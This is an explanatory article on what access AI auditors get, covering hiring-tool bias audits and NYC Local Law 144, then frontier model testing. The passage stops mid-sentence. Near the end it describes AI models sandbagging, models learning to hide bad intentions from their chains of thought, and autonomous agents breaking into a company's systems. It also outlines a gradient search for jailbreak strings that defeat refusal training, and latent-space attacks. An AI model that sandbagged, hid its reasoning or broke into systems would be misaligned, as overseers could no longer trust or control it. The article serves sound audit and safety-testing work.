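# Outcome data or model internals: what access AI auditors ask for, and why

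## What kinds of access can an auditor be given?

An AI audit is a systematic check of how an AI system was built and how it behaves, against criteria fixed in advance. Because independent auditors do not control the systems they examine, they depend on what a company or a court gives them, which may be a login, a spreadsheet of past decisions, a folder of internal documents or the model itself. All of these are called access, and two communities of auditors want different kinds.

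Harms auditors check whether systems already in use discriminate, make errors or otherwise harm the people they affect. They include academics, journalists, regulators and, where a law demands an audit, firms that audit for a fee. Much of their method comes from the social sciences, where researchers have long sent employers pairs of matched job applications and counted the replies. One example of a system they might audit is a hiring tool that ranks applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes a possible design, in which the tool sorts each applicant into a job category, runs the algorithm for that category, computes a score between 0 and 1, and applies a cut-off to get a recommendation. The vendor that built the tool is called the developer, and the employer that uses it is called the deployer.

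Frontier testers also work from outside the developer, but they test the most capable general-purpose models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, such as skill at cyberattacks. They include the research organisations METR and Apollo Research, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as "frontier" if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art. The example used here is a general-purpose model that its developer plans to release in a few weeks. The public has not used it yet, though the developer's staff may already use it every day.

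### Five kinds of access

The usual vocabulary comes from security and software testing, where a "black box" is a program that the tester can run but not open. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, apply it to AI and add two terms of their own. (They also argue, as their title announces, that auditors need more than black-box access, but the definitions do not depend on that argument.)

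*Black-box access* lets the auditor design inputs, send them to the system and analyse the outputs. The auditor can then run a test set, which is a fixed list of questions with known answers. The auditor can also attack the system by hand, by automated trial and error, or with inputs first developed on a different, open model.

*Grey-box access* adds some information from inside the model. The amount varies widely, but the usual example is the probability that the model assigned to each possible output. An auditor who can see that a refusal had a probability of 51 per cent knows that the model was almost as likely not to refuse, and can reword the request to see how the probability changes.

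A neural network contains a very large set of learned numbers called weights. To turn an input into an output, it computes layer after layer of intermediate numbers called activations. Gradients measure how much a result would change if a weight or the input changed slightly, and training uses them to adjust the weights. *White-box access* is full access to the weights, activations and gradients, plus the ability to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples.

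*De facto white-box access* lets the auditor run any such analysis through an interface without being able to copy the weights. Casper and colleagues coined the term, and they class this access as a very light shade of grey. In their table of auditing techniques, it differs from white-box access in only one row, copying the system's parameters. OpenAI already offered a partial version when they wrote, letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 on its servers without giving them the weights.

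*Outside-the-box access*, the other term the paper coined, is information about how people built and deployed the system. It includes source code, documentation, training data, the settings of the training run, the developer's own test results and what the paper calls "deployment details". It can range from a model card, which is a short summary of a model's properties, to the complete documentation of training and testing.

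For the two cases the levels come to roughly this:

| Access | Hiring tool | General-purpose model before release |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | A login. The auditor submits invented applications and sees the ranking. | An interface for prompts. The tester sends requests and reads the answers. |
| Grey-box | Also the raw score behind each recommendation. | Also the probability of each next piece of text. |
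| De facto white-box | The auditor can trace, on the vendor's servers, which parts of an application move the score. | The tester can read activations, compute gradients and fine-tune, all on the developer's servers. |
| White-box | The model file. | The weights. |
| Outside-the-box | The vendor's documentation, the data from which the tool learned, the vendor's own bias tests, the employer's settings. | Descriptions of the training data, design documents, the developer's internal test results. |

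### Why the levels do not form one ladder

Each level of access from black-box to white-box includes the one before it. For example, Cen and Alur point out that anyone who has the weights can compute the probabilities. Outside-the-box access is separate from these levels. An auditor may have every document about the hiring tool but no way to submit an application to it, and could not rebuild the tool from its training data, because the same data can produce many different models. Conversely, a tester may have a model's weights but no documentation of how the developer trained it.

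Auditors who study harms also care about two other kinds of material, which fit these categories even less well. Outcome data are records of what a system decided or produced for real people and, where known, what happened to them afterwards. For a hiring tool, they would show who applied, how the tool ranked them, who got an interview and who got the job. Deployment logs are the stored inputs, outputs and actions of a system in actual use, including use inside the developer. An unreleased model has only internal logs.

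Writers on access disagree about where such records belong. Casper and colleagues count "deployment details" as outside-the-box access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) put logs under grey-box access in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, which is about investigating AI systems after an incident. Their grey-box investigator has the logs, the prompts, the documents the system looks up and the traces of its actions, but not the weights or the training data. The typical example is a company that deploys somebody else's model. Casper and colleagues, by contrast, give probabilities and activations as examples of grey-box access. The two papers also differ on training data, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun include in white-box access. They call their categories idealised and acknowledge that a real investigator may have weights without training data, or logs without the instructions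 the system was running under.

Other papers classify access to a system's records differently. *Access Denied* (2025), a study of data access for fairness audits, treats an auditor who can observe only a sample of a system's inputs and outputs as having black-box access. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, count a regulator's review of documentation or logs as grey-box or white-box work. Brundage and colleagues include samples of internal logs in their definition of grey-box access, but their list of access types puts system logs under "system information", a separate category from "system access". "Grey-box access" in a contract could therefore mean word probabilities or a year of logs, and an auditor who needed one would have little use for the other.

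The muddle has a cause, which a formula makes plain. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measure the fairness gap of a model as the difference between its average outputs for two groups. In slightly simplified notation:

$\Delta = |E_{x \sim P_1}[f(x)] - E_{x \sim P_0}[f(x)]|$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is one person's data, and $P_1$ and $P_0$ describe the people in each group. White-box access gives the auditor all of $f$ but no information about $P_1$ or $P_0$, because the weights don't show who applied for the job. Records give the auditor a sample of the people and the outputs they received, but not what $f$ would output for anyone else. Different companies may hold the weights and the records, as when a vendor has the weights of a hiring tool and the employer knows whom it hired.

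Some recent work has therefore stopped using a single scale. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) rates access to the model, information about it and time for testing separately, but in the three overall levels it proposes, model access and information rise together. Goyal and colleagues vary model access, data and computing power independently. Their "data" is the number of queries the auditor makes, so outcome data would need another axis; they name documentation and logs as axes that others could add. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also lists outsiders' access to models and access to user logs as separate problems.

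### Querying a system and receiving its records

Auditors who query a system choose its inputs, while those who receive its records have to work with whatever inputs it was given in use. Social scientists call this the difference between experiment and observation. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) notes that people use the word "audit" for both, although the audit studies of the social sciences are experiments by definition. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) summarises several designs of each kind that harms auditors have named. In a sock puppet audit, researchers create fake accounts and vary what those accounts do. In a noninvasive user audit, real people hand over what a platform showed them, and the researchers don't control any of the inputs.

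With query access to the hiring tool, an auditor can submit two applications that differ only in the first name, or invent a kind of applicant who has never applied. The tool returns a score or a rank. Records include last year's applicants in their actual proportions, and perhaps what happened to them afterwards, which queries can't provide. With query access to the unreleased model, a tester might ask it for help with an attack. Internal logs would contain what the developer's staff asked the model to do and what it did in response.

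Cen and Alur make a related distinction between prospective audits, which can test situations that have not arisen yet, and retrospective audits, which examine past behaviour. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, provides for both. It requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, based on a comparison of selection rates called the impact ratio. The city's rules call for "historical data" from actual use. They permit querying the tool with "test data", such as invented applicants, only when there are too few historical data for a statistically significant result.

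Black-box access is easy to confuse with observing a system's outputs. Cen and Alur define black-box access as the ability to make queries of the auditor's choice, but they give the example of observing the ratings that a hiring algorithm assigns to job applicants. That example fits their definition only if the auditor chose the applicants.

Auditors often have one kind of access without the other. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, using individual records obtained through a public records request. *Access Denied* describes how a later audit of an immigration agency's risk tool relied on court orders. The same division in access has since affected an investigation of frontier AI. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six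 days at OpenAI's offices investigating. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could not query the main model involved, so anything they learned about its behaviour came from sources other than their own prompts.

An auditor who queries a system tests its current version, which the provider may have changed since the event that interests the auditor. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose addressing this with "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact version and configuration that produced it. Records can cover the original event, but only if somebody kept them. The full text in a language model's context when it acted is usually lost after the request unless the operator logged it.

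### The bare model and the product around it

"Black-box access" can also refer to access to different systems. A chatbot combines a model with other parts, including standing instructions (the system prompt), filters on inputs and outputs, and tools such as web search. Programmers can reach the model more directly through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit study of chatbots, notes that chat interfaces can contain moderation filters and special rules that greatly change what the model outputs.

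Frontier testers often ask for an unfiltered endpoint instead of the public API. This is an interface to a model with the filters off, or to a version trained not to refuse. Brundage and colleagues list both "production" variants, which keep every safeguard in place for studying real-world behaviour, and "low-mitigation" variants, which let testers measure ability without refusals getting in the way. Charnock and colleagues classify access to versions without refusal training or with filters switched off as black-box, because the tester still only sends inputs and reads outputs. Under this classification, a tester with an unfiltered endpoint has the same level of access as a member of the public with a chat account.

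The difference between a model and the product built on it can be partly measured. Between March and May 2026, Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent identical prompts, within seconds of each other, to seven chat systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and to the matching APIs (*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, 2026). Across nine benchmarks, the API answers scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. Adding publicly circulated copies of the system prompts and varying the API's settings did not reliably close the gap between the APIs and the chat systems. But the providers do not reveal exactly which saved version of a model answers in the chat window, so some of the difference may come from the models themselves and not from the layers around them.

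An auditor who cannot query the real product at scale sometimes builds a copy from the same underlying model. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) warns that the copy may not behave like the original and recommends at least a small manual audit of the real chatbot as a check.

The same question arises with the hiring tool. Its model produces a score, but an applicant's outcome also depends on the cut-off, the employer's other rules and what the recruiter does next. Cen and Alur observe that New York's rules do not specify whether the bias audit covers the tool alone, the whole hiring process or some part of it.

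## What do harms auditors ask for, and what can they find with it?

Harms auditors mostly ask for records of decisions, labels showing which group each person in those records belongs to, and documentation of how people built and used the system. The requests come from academics, civil liberties organisations and research institutes, who all complain that outsiders have no right to any of it.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares AI auditing with thirteen audit schemes in other fields, including those for financial statements, clinical trials and nursing homes. All thirteen give auditors some access to confidential information. A nursing-home inspector, for instance, can visit the site, read clinical records and interview people. Outside auditors of AI usually have no such access, and Raji and colleagues consider this the most significant vulnerability of AI auditing.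 Some auditors have also met legal resistance. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers studying how it delivers advertisements, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups that monitored it.

Auditors invited by a company can also get little information. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. According to Raji and colleagues, the auditors reviewed the documentation of only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Social scientists who worked with Facebook received their data late and incomplete, without a clear data dictionary (a list explaining what each column means).

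Other groups have made more specific demands. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), the AI Now Institute asked public agencies to publish a list of the automated decision systems they use and to let outside researchers review them. The Algorithmic Justice League's *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), which drew on a survey of 152 people in the field, called for laws requiring that people be told when an algorithm is used to make decisions about them, for disclosure of the main findings of audits, and for a standard way to report harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical Methods for Regulatory Inspection of Algorithmic Systems* (2021) described six ways to inspect an online platform. Only the code audit involves looking inside the system. The others rely on users' reports, data collected from the platform, or real or fake accounts.

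These groups prefer records because they want to know how a system treats the people it is used on. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, a comment on draft rules for the city's hiring law, described the law as making employers account for how their systems behave toward "the actual population of job seekers". Auditors need records to find out how many of those people a tool turned away.

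Harms auditors want access to the systems themselves as well as records. Raji and colleagues also propose mediated access, modeled on that of the US standards institute NIST, which tests companies' face recognition software through a custom interface. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), two of whose authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union, recommends that lawmakers consider de facto white-box access where feasible.

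### Selection rates and error rates

Suppose a hiring tool assesses 1,000 applicants from group A and 400 from group B. It selects 300 from A and 84 from B, so the selection rates are 30 per cent and 21 per cent. The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group:

$\text{impact ratio for B} = \frac{84/400}{300/1000} = \frac{0.21}{0.30} = 0.70$

US federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. The EEOC, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, calls this "four-fifths rule" a rule of thumb, and it is not the legal standard for discrimination. It also ignores sample size. If the tool favoured neither group, a gap of nine points among 1,400 applicants would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. But if three of ten applicants from A and one of four from B succeeded,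 the ratio would be 0.83, and one fewer success in B would reduce it to zero.

To calculate the ratio, the auditor needs only each person's group and whether the tool selected them. The ratio therefore can't show whether the tool was right about anyone. To check that, the auditor also needs to know how people did afterwards.

Two hypothetical employers hired every applicant for a trial period and stored the tool's recommendations without acting on them. The results for group A were the same at both employers. For group B, the tool selected 84 out of 400 applicants at each, so the impact ratio is 0.70 in both cases. "Suitable" here means the person did the job well.

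| | Group A, both employers | Group B, first employer | Group B, second employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Suitable applicants | 400 | 160 | 90 |
| Suitable and selected | 240 | 72 | 54 |
| Unsuitable and selected | 60 | 12 | 30 |
| Suitable applicants whom the tool rejected (false negative rate) | 40% | 55% | 40% |
| Unsuitable applicants whom the tool selected (false positive rate) | 10% | 5% | 10% |
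| Selected applicants who were suitable | 80% | 86% | 64% |

At the first employer, equal shares of both groups could do the job, but the tool rejected 55 per cent of the suitable applicants in group B and 40 per cent of those in group A. At the second employer, the tool made both kinds of error about equally often in the two groups. The low impact ratio there arose because a smaller share of group B's applicants were suitable. That could still be a concern, for instance about where the employer advertises, but it calls for a different remedy.

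The second employer's figures also contain a new disagreement. Someone defending the tool can point to the equal error rates. A critic can reply that a recommendation means less for group B, because only 64 per cent of the people recommended from that group did well, against 80 per cent from A. Both are right, and no adjustment of the cut-off would satisfy both. Alexandra Chouldechova showed why in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Write $p$ for the share of a group that is suitable, FPR and FNR for the two error rates, and PPV for the share of selected people who are suitable. The definitions then imply:

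$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR})$

If $p$ differs between two groups and the tool selects at least some suitable people from each, the other three quantities can all be the same in both groups only if the tool never selects anyone unsuitable.

ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, and reported that its false positive rates were higher for Black defendants. The developer answered that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to about the same rate of reoffending in each group. As Vadlamani and colleagues observe, the two sides reached opposite conclusions from the same underlying data. More records would not have ended the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about which errors matter. Raji and colleagues suggest that auditors start from existing law and ask, for example, whether an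 advertising platform violates a specific provision of the Fair Housing Act, rather than whether "there is bias".

### When group labels are missing

All of these calculations require knowing who belongs to which group. Applicants often decline to say, and some employers don't ask, partly because this information is sensitive personal data. Missing group data can change the result.

Gerchick and colleagues propose a simple way to calculate how much. Let $n$ be the number of applicants known to belong to a group, $s$ the number of those whom the tool selected, and $x$ the number of applicants without a label. If all the unlabelled people belonged to the group, its selection rate would lie between these limits:

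$\frac{s}{n+x} \leq \text{selection rate} \leq \frac{s+x}{n+x}$

Suppose that another 100 people applied to the employer in the example without stating their group. The selection rate for B could then be anywhere from 16.8 per cent (84/500) to 36.8 per cent (184/500). With A's rate at 30 per cent, the impact ratio would be between 0.56 and 1.23.

An auditor can narrow the range by counting how many of the unlabelled people the tool selected, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits report this number. Suppose the tool selected 25 and rejected 75. The ratio could then range from 0.56, if all 25 belong to group A and all 75 to group B, to 0.92, if the groups are reversed. The four-fifths threshold of 0.8 lies within that range, so the auditor still can't tell whether the tool passes.

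These extremes are unlikely, but it may also be wrong to assume that people who withhold their group resemble those who state it, because someone who expects discrimination has a reason to withhold it.

Auditors who have no labels at all sometimes infer them. A widely used method in the United States, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines a person's surname with their address. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises lenders, described its version in *Using Publicly Available Information to Proxy for Unidentified Race and Ethnicity* (2014). Census data show how people with a given surname divide among racial and ethnic groups, and what share of each group lives in a given neighbourhood. For group $g$, surname $s$ and address $a$, the method computes:

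$P(g \mid s, a) \propto P(g \mid s) \cdot P(a \mid g)$

The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within a group. It also works better for some groups than for others. Many Black and white Americans have the same surnames, so the formula relies mainly on address to tell them apart, and address is a poor guide in mixed neighbourhoods. Further errors arise when people take a spouse's surname or move house.

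Even random errors in the proxy distort the result, by making the gap between the groups look smaller. Suppose the proxy puts 20 per cent of each group into the other. It would then label 520 people as B, of whom 320 are members of B and 200 are members of A. The tool would have selected about 127 of those 520, or 24.5 per cent, compared with 29.2 per cent of the 880 people labelled A. The impact ratio would be 0.84 instead of 0.70, so a tool that fails the four-fifths rule would appear to pass it.

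Errors that are not random can instead make the gap between groups look larger than it is. If members of group B who live in mostly-B neighbourhoods do worse than other members of B, an address-based proxy will pick out those worse-off members and exaggerate the gap. An auditor can correct for such errors only by checking the proxy against a sample of people whose group is known, so the auditor still needs some real labels.

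### Documentation and the health-risk score

Documentation can show what designers wanted a system to do, which records of its decisions do not reveal. In an example from Cen and Alur, one objective of Facebook's News Feed algorithm around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as "likes". The company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public heard of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify the weighting or drop it.

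An auditor who asks for documents depends on someone having written them. A state audit of New York City's own use of AI found that the city relies on its agencies to report their own tools (City & State, August 2026). The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of algorithmic tools, but a count of reported tools can't show how many the agencies left out.

The best example of what auditors can find with documentation and records together comes from medicine. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial score that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. At the hospital they examined, the programme automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment and asked doctors to consider their patients above the 55th.

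The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. The records included each patient's risk score, diagnoses, test results and medical costs. The researchers also knew which inputs the algorithm used and what its developer had trained it to predict.

The researchers compared Black and white patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic conditions than white patients, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. Tests of blood pressure, diabetes control and other measures also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. The researchers estimated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7 per cent to 46.5 per cent.

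This happened because the developer had trained the algorithm to predict patients' future medical costs, as a stand-in for how much care they would need. But Black patients had less access to care, which was part of the reason they cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. When Obermeyer and colleagues checked the scores against costs, they found little difference between the groups, so the algorithm was predicting costs as it had been trained to do.

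An auditor with only the scores, race labels and costs could have concluded that the tool was fair. The researchers used the diagnoses to find the disparity and their knowledge of the training objective to explain it. They then tested the explanation by training new models on different objectives. When a model predicted chronic conditions instead of total costs, the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group rose from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent. The developer repeated the main analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Working with the researchers, it found that a target combining health and cost reduced the disparity by 84 per cent.

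The researchers needed no gradients or activations for any of this, but they did need far more than a table of selection rates, which is almost all that New York City's required hiring audits use.

### Local Law 144, an audit law built on outcome data

Local Law 144 is the most direct test so far of whether a law can expose discrimination by requiring statistics on outcomes. Employers that use a hiring tool must have an independent auditor do a yearly bias audit of it, publish a summary on their websites, and tell job seekers that they use the tool.

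The audit must report an impact ratio for each sex, for each race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor compares selection rates. If it only scores them, the auditor compares "scoring rates", the share of each group that scored above the whole sample's median. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data. They must state how many applicants had no group label, but according to Cen and Alur they are not allowed to infer the missing labels. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

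The median is a poor substitute for the cut-off an employer applies. In the example above, suppose 520 of the 1,000 applicants from group A and 180 of the 400 from group B scored above the median. The scoring rates are then 52 and 45 per cent, and an audit that follows the rules would report an impact ratio of 0.87, even though the ratio is 0.70 among the 384 people the employer takes.

The data are also divided among several parties. The law binds employers, but Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) note in *Null Compliance* that most employers lease their tools from vendors, who train and maintain the models. The employer and its auditor typically have no direct access to the vendor's internal systems or training data. Employers may use figures pooled from several customers of the same vendor, and Gerchick and colleagues found that readers often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any,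 came from the employer that posted the audit.

#### Who published an audit

Five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to job seekers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

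The other employers may not have broken the law. An employer has to comply only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, which the city defines by how much weight the employer gives to the tool's output. The law can therefore cover one employer but not another that uses the same model. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions said it did not. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer was supposed to have one.

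Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but employers had a reason to withhold bad results. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine for non-compliance at $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. They also know of one employer that took its report down before the study began. An archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories, although the employer may have removed the report for another reason, such as no longer using the tool.

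Interviews with people who do these audits support the suspicion. Auditors told Groves and colleagues, for *Auditing Work* (2024), that many of the tools on the market, and possibly most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

#### What the audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues later collected a larger set of 116 audits published between July 2023 and November 2024. Of these, 53 per cent contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. One audit can contain dozens of ratios, so a large share of audits can contain a low ratio even when only a small share of all ratios are low, as in the earlier figure. All the low ratios appeared in comparisons by race or by race and sex together, so a law that required results only by sex would have revealed none of them.

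Missing race and sex labels matter more. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants lacked them, and in several the unlabelled applicants far outnumbered the labelled ones. Using the limits described above, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8 if all the unlabelled applicants belonged to the group in question. The figure fell to 28 per cent when they assumed that unlabelled applicants were distributed like the others, but they consider this unlikely, given other research on who discloses such data. Because the true figure is unknown, a reader can't take a published ratio above 0.8 as evidence that the tool meets the four-fifths rule.

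About 16 per cent of the audit reports relied on test data instead of records from real use. In one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and in another the test data produced identical selection rates for every group. Auditors can't use test data to find out what happened to real applicants, and they can't learn anything about the tool from made-up scores either.

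Gerchick and colleagues also could not find the date when the employer first used the tool in 86 per cent of the audits, though the law requires it. Some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so anyone who had not saved the old version could not compare them. Gerchick and colleagues therefore recommend a public register of audits, version numbers for tools, and a ban on overwriting old reports.

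#### How the city enforced it

According to Wright and colleagues, the law gives the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection no power to start its own investigations or demand records, so the department relies on complaints. But job seekers seldom know that a tool has screened them, and if the employer posts no notice, they have nothing to complain about.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. According to the Comptroller's own summary, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble spotting violations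 when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

The Comptroller's staff also repeated some of the department's work. The department had examined 32 companies and flagged one problem. The Comptroller's team reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, so a difference in the sample can't explain the gap. The 17 are only potential violations because state auditors, like everyone else, can't be sure which tools the law covers.

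The audit made 13 recommendations (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has committed to adopting most of them. (DCI has an interest because it produced about a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.) It is unclear whether enforcement has improved since. An August 2026 Washington Legal Foundation bulletin on state and local rules for AI in employment still gave the December audit as the development to know about for Local Law 144.

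New York's experience is weak evidence against outcome data in general, because the city asked for a narrow statistic, let employers decide whether they had to produce it, and had no way to see the records behind it. A regulator with the right to demand the decision records could recompute the ratios at the cut-off employers actually used and count the unlabelled applicants. EU law already gives some researchers a right to data from large online platforms, though not from employers.

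### What the records leave out

Some gaps would remain even for a regulator with complete records. The impact ratio compares people who applied, so a change in who applies can change the ratio. Suppose 120 people from group B, all of whom the tool would have rejected, hear about it and don't apply. The tool now selects 84 of 280 applicants from B, or 30 per cent, and the impact ratio rises from 0.70 to 1, even though the tool hasn't changed and nobody new has got a job. The notices under Local Law 144 could have this effect, since their purpose is to let job seekers avoid tools they distrust.

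People may also never hear of a job because the advertisement isn't shown to them. Raji and colleagues cite repeated audits which found that Facebook's advertising system kept discriminating in how it distributed job and housing advertisements after the company had said this would stop. The employer's records don't include people who did not see the advertisement, so an auditor would need the platform's delivery records or would have to place test advertisements to find them.

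The other large gap concerns the people the tool rejected. The table of error rates above assumed that both employers had hired everyone for a trial period, but real employers see only how the people they hire perform. At the first employer, that would be 84 people from group B, of whom 72 did well. Any number of the 316 it rejected could have been suitable, so the false negative rate for group B could be anywhere from zero to 81 per cent. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It also affects COMPAS, because defendants whom judges keep in jail have little opportunity to reoffend, and welfare-fraud models, because agencies learn most about the claimants they choose to investigate.

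The auditor can still compare the people who were hired. If 86 per cent of those from group B did well and 80 per cent of those from group A did, the tool may have applied a stricter standard to group B. But these rates can differ even when the standard is the same, for example if group B includes more candidates far above the cut-off. The performance ratings may also be biased if supervisors judge the two groups differently.

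An employer could fill part of this gap by hiring a few applicants at random from below the cut-off and seeing how they do, though some of those hires would turn out badly. Obermeyer and colleagues did not need such an experiment, because hospitals record illnesses whether or not a patient has been offered extra care. The researchers could therefore see how sick patients were even when their scores had not qualified them for that care.

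## What do frontier testers ask for, and what does each kind of access let them do?

Frontier testers want to find dangerous abilities before a model is released. At that stage nobody outside the developer has used it, so there are no outcomes to count, such as rejected applicants or misjudged patients. Testers therefore ask for the model itself, and for permission to do things to it that customers can't.

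Frontier testers worry most about false negatives, tests that find no dangerous ability in a model that has one. A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability, because its training or filters block the answer, because the tester asked badly, or because it is performing worse than it can, which testers call sandbagging. A wrong or missing answer looks much the same in all these cases. Most of the access testers request helps them tell these causes apart.

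### Unfiltered endpoints and raw chains of thought

An unfiltered endpoint lets the tester ask the same questions of a model with and without its safeguards. Suppose the normal version correctly answers 5 of 100 questions about planning a cyberattack and refuses 90, while the unfiltered version correctly answers 60. The higher score estimates what an attacker could get by bypassing the safeguards, and the difference between the scores shows how much the safeguards block. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), organisations that test for cyber and biological risks have received both kinds of model. OpenAI also gave biology experts a model trained never to refuse. The experts tested it on their own scenarios and scored how much its answers would help a novice.

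An unfiltered endpoint rules out only one explanation for a low score. The model may still be sandbagging, or the tester may have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools. To check for these problems, testers want the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* describes training its o-series models to produce a long chain of thought, in which they try different strategies and recognise mistakes. Customers often see only a summary. In the raw text, a tester might find that the model worked out the right answer and then gave a wrong one, that it guessed it was being tested, or that a broken tool made the task impossible.

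A chain of thought is useful evidence only to the extent that it reflects the computation that produces the answer. If a developer penalises a model during training for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out but behave the same way. Testers therefore also need to know how the developer trained the model.

### Output probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually picks each one at random according to the probabilities it has computed. Testers ask for the logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities.

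They matter most for rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer to some prompt once in 1,000 tries, the chance of missing it in $n$ tries is $0.999^n$, so a tester needs about 3,000 tries to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once. If the interface can score text that the tester supplies, the tester can instead write a dangerous answer $y$ to the prompt $x$ and compute its probability by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

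$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The result applies to one exact wording, and the model could express the same content in many other ways, so the true probability of a dangerous answer is higher.

Probabilities also make ordinary test scores less noisy. If a model has a 60 per cent chance of getting each of 100 multiple-choice questions right, luck alone will typically move its score about five points away from 60. A tester who can read the probabilities gets 60 directly. The gain is smaller for a model that reasons first, because the probability of its answer depends on its chain of thought, and the tester still has to sample many chains.

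### Gradients and activations

Testers use gradients to search for inputs that make a model fail. A common version of the search starts with a request that the model refuses, followed by a string of filler tokens. The tester picks a target, such as the opening words of a compliant answer, and defines the loss $L$ as the negative log-probability of that target. Inside the model, each token $a$ is represented by a list of numbers, $e_a$. The gradient of the loss with respect to those numbers gives an estimate of what would happen if the tester replaced token $a$ with token $b$:

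$\Delta L \approx (e_b - e_a) \cdot \nabla_{e_a} L$

With 20 filler tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about two million possible single-token replacements. One gradient computation ranks them all. The tester then runs the model on a few hundred of the most promising, keeps the best and repeats the process. The resulting string may look like nonsense, but if it gets the model to comply, the tester has shown that the refusal training can fail. A search that finds no such string is weaker evidence, because another method might succeed.

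In a latent-space attack, the tester changes the model's activations directly and leaves the input alone. A successful attack shows that the model is still capable of the behaviour, so an attack nobody has discovered yet might elicit it. It doesn't prove that anyone could get the same behaviour by typing, because ordinary users can't change the activations directly.

Testers can also read activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a concept. To look for sandbagging, a tester could instruct the model to answer some questions as well as it can and others deliberately badly, and record the activations $h$ each time. The tester then fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

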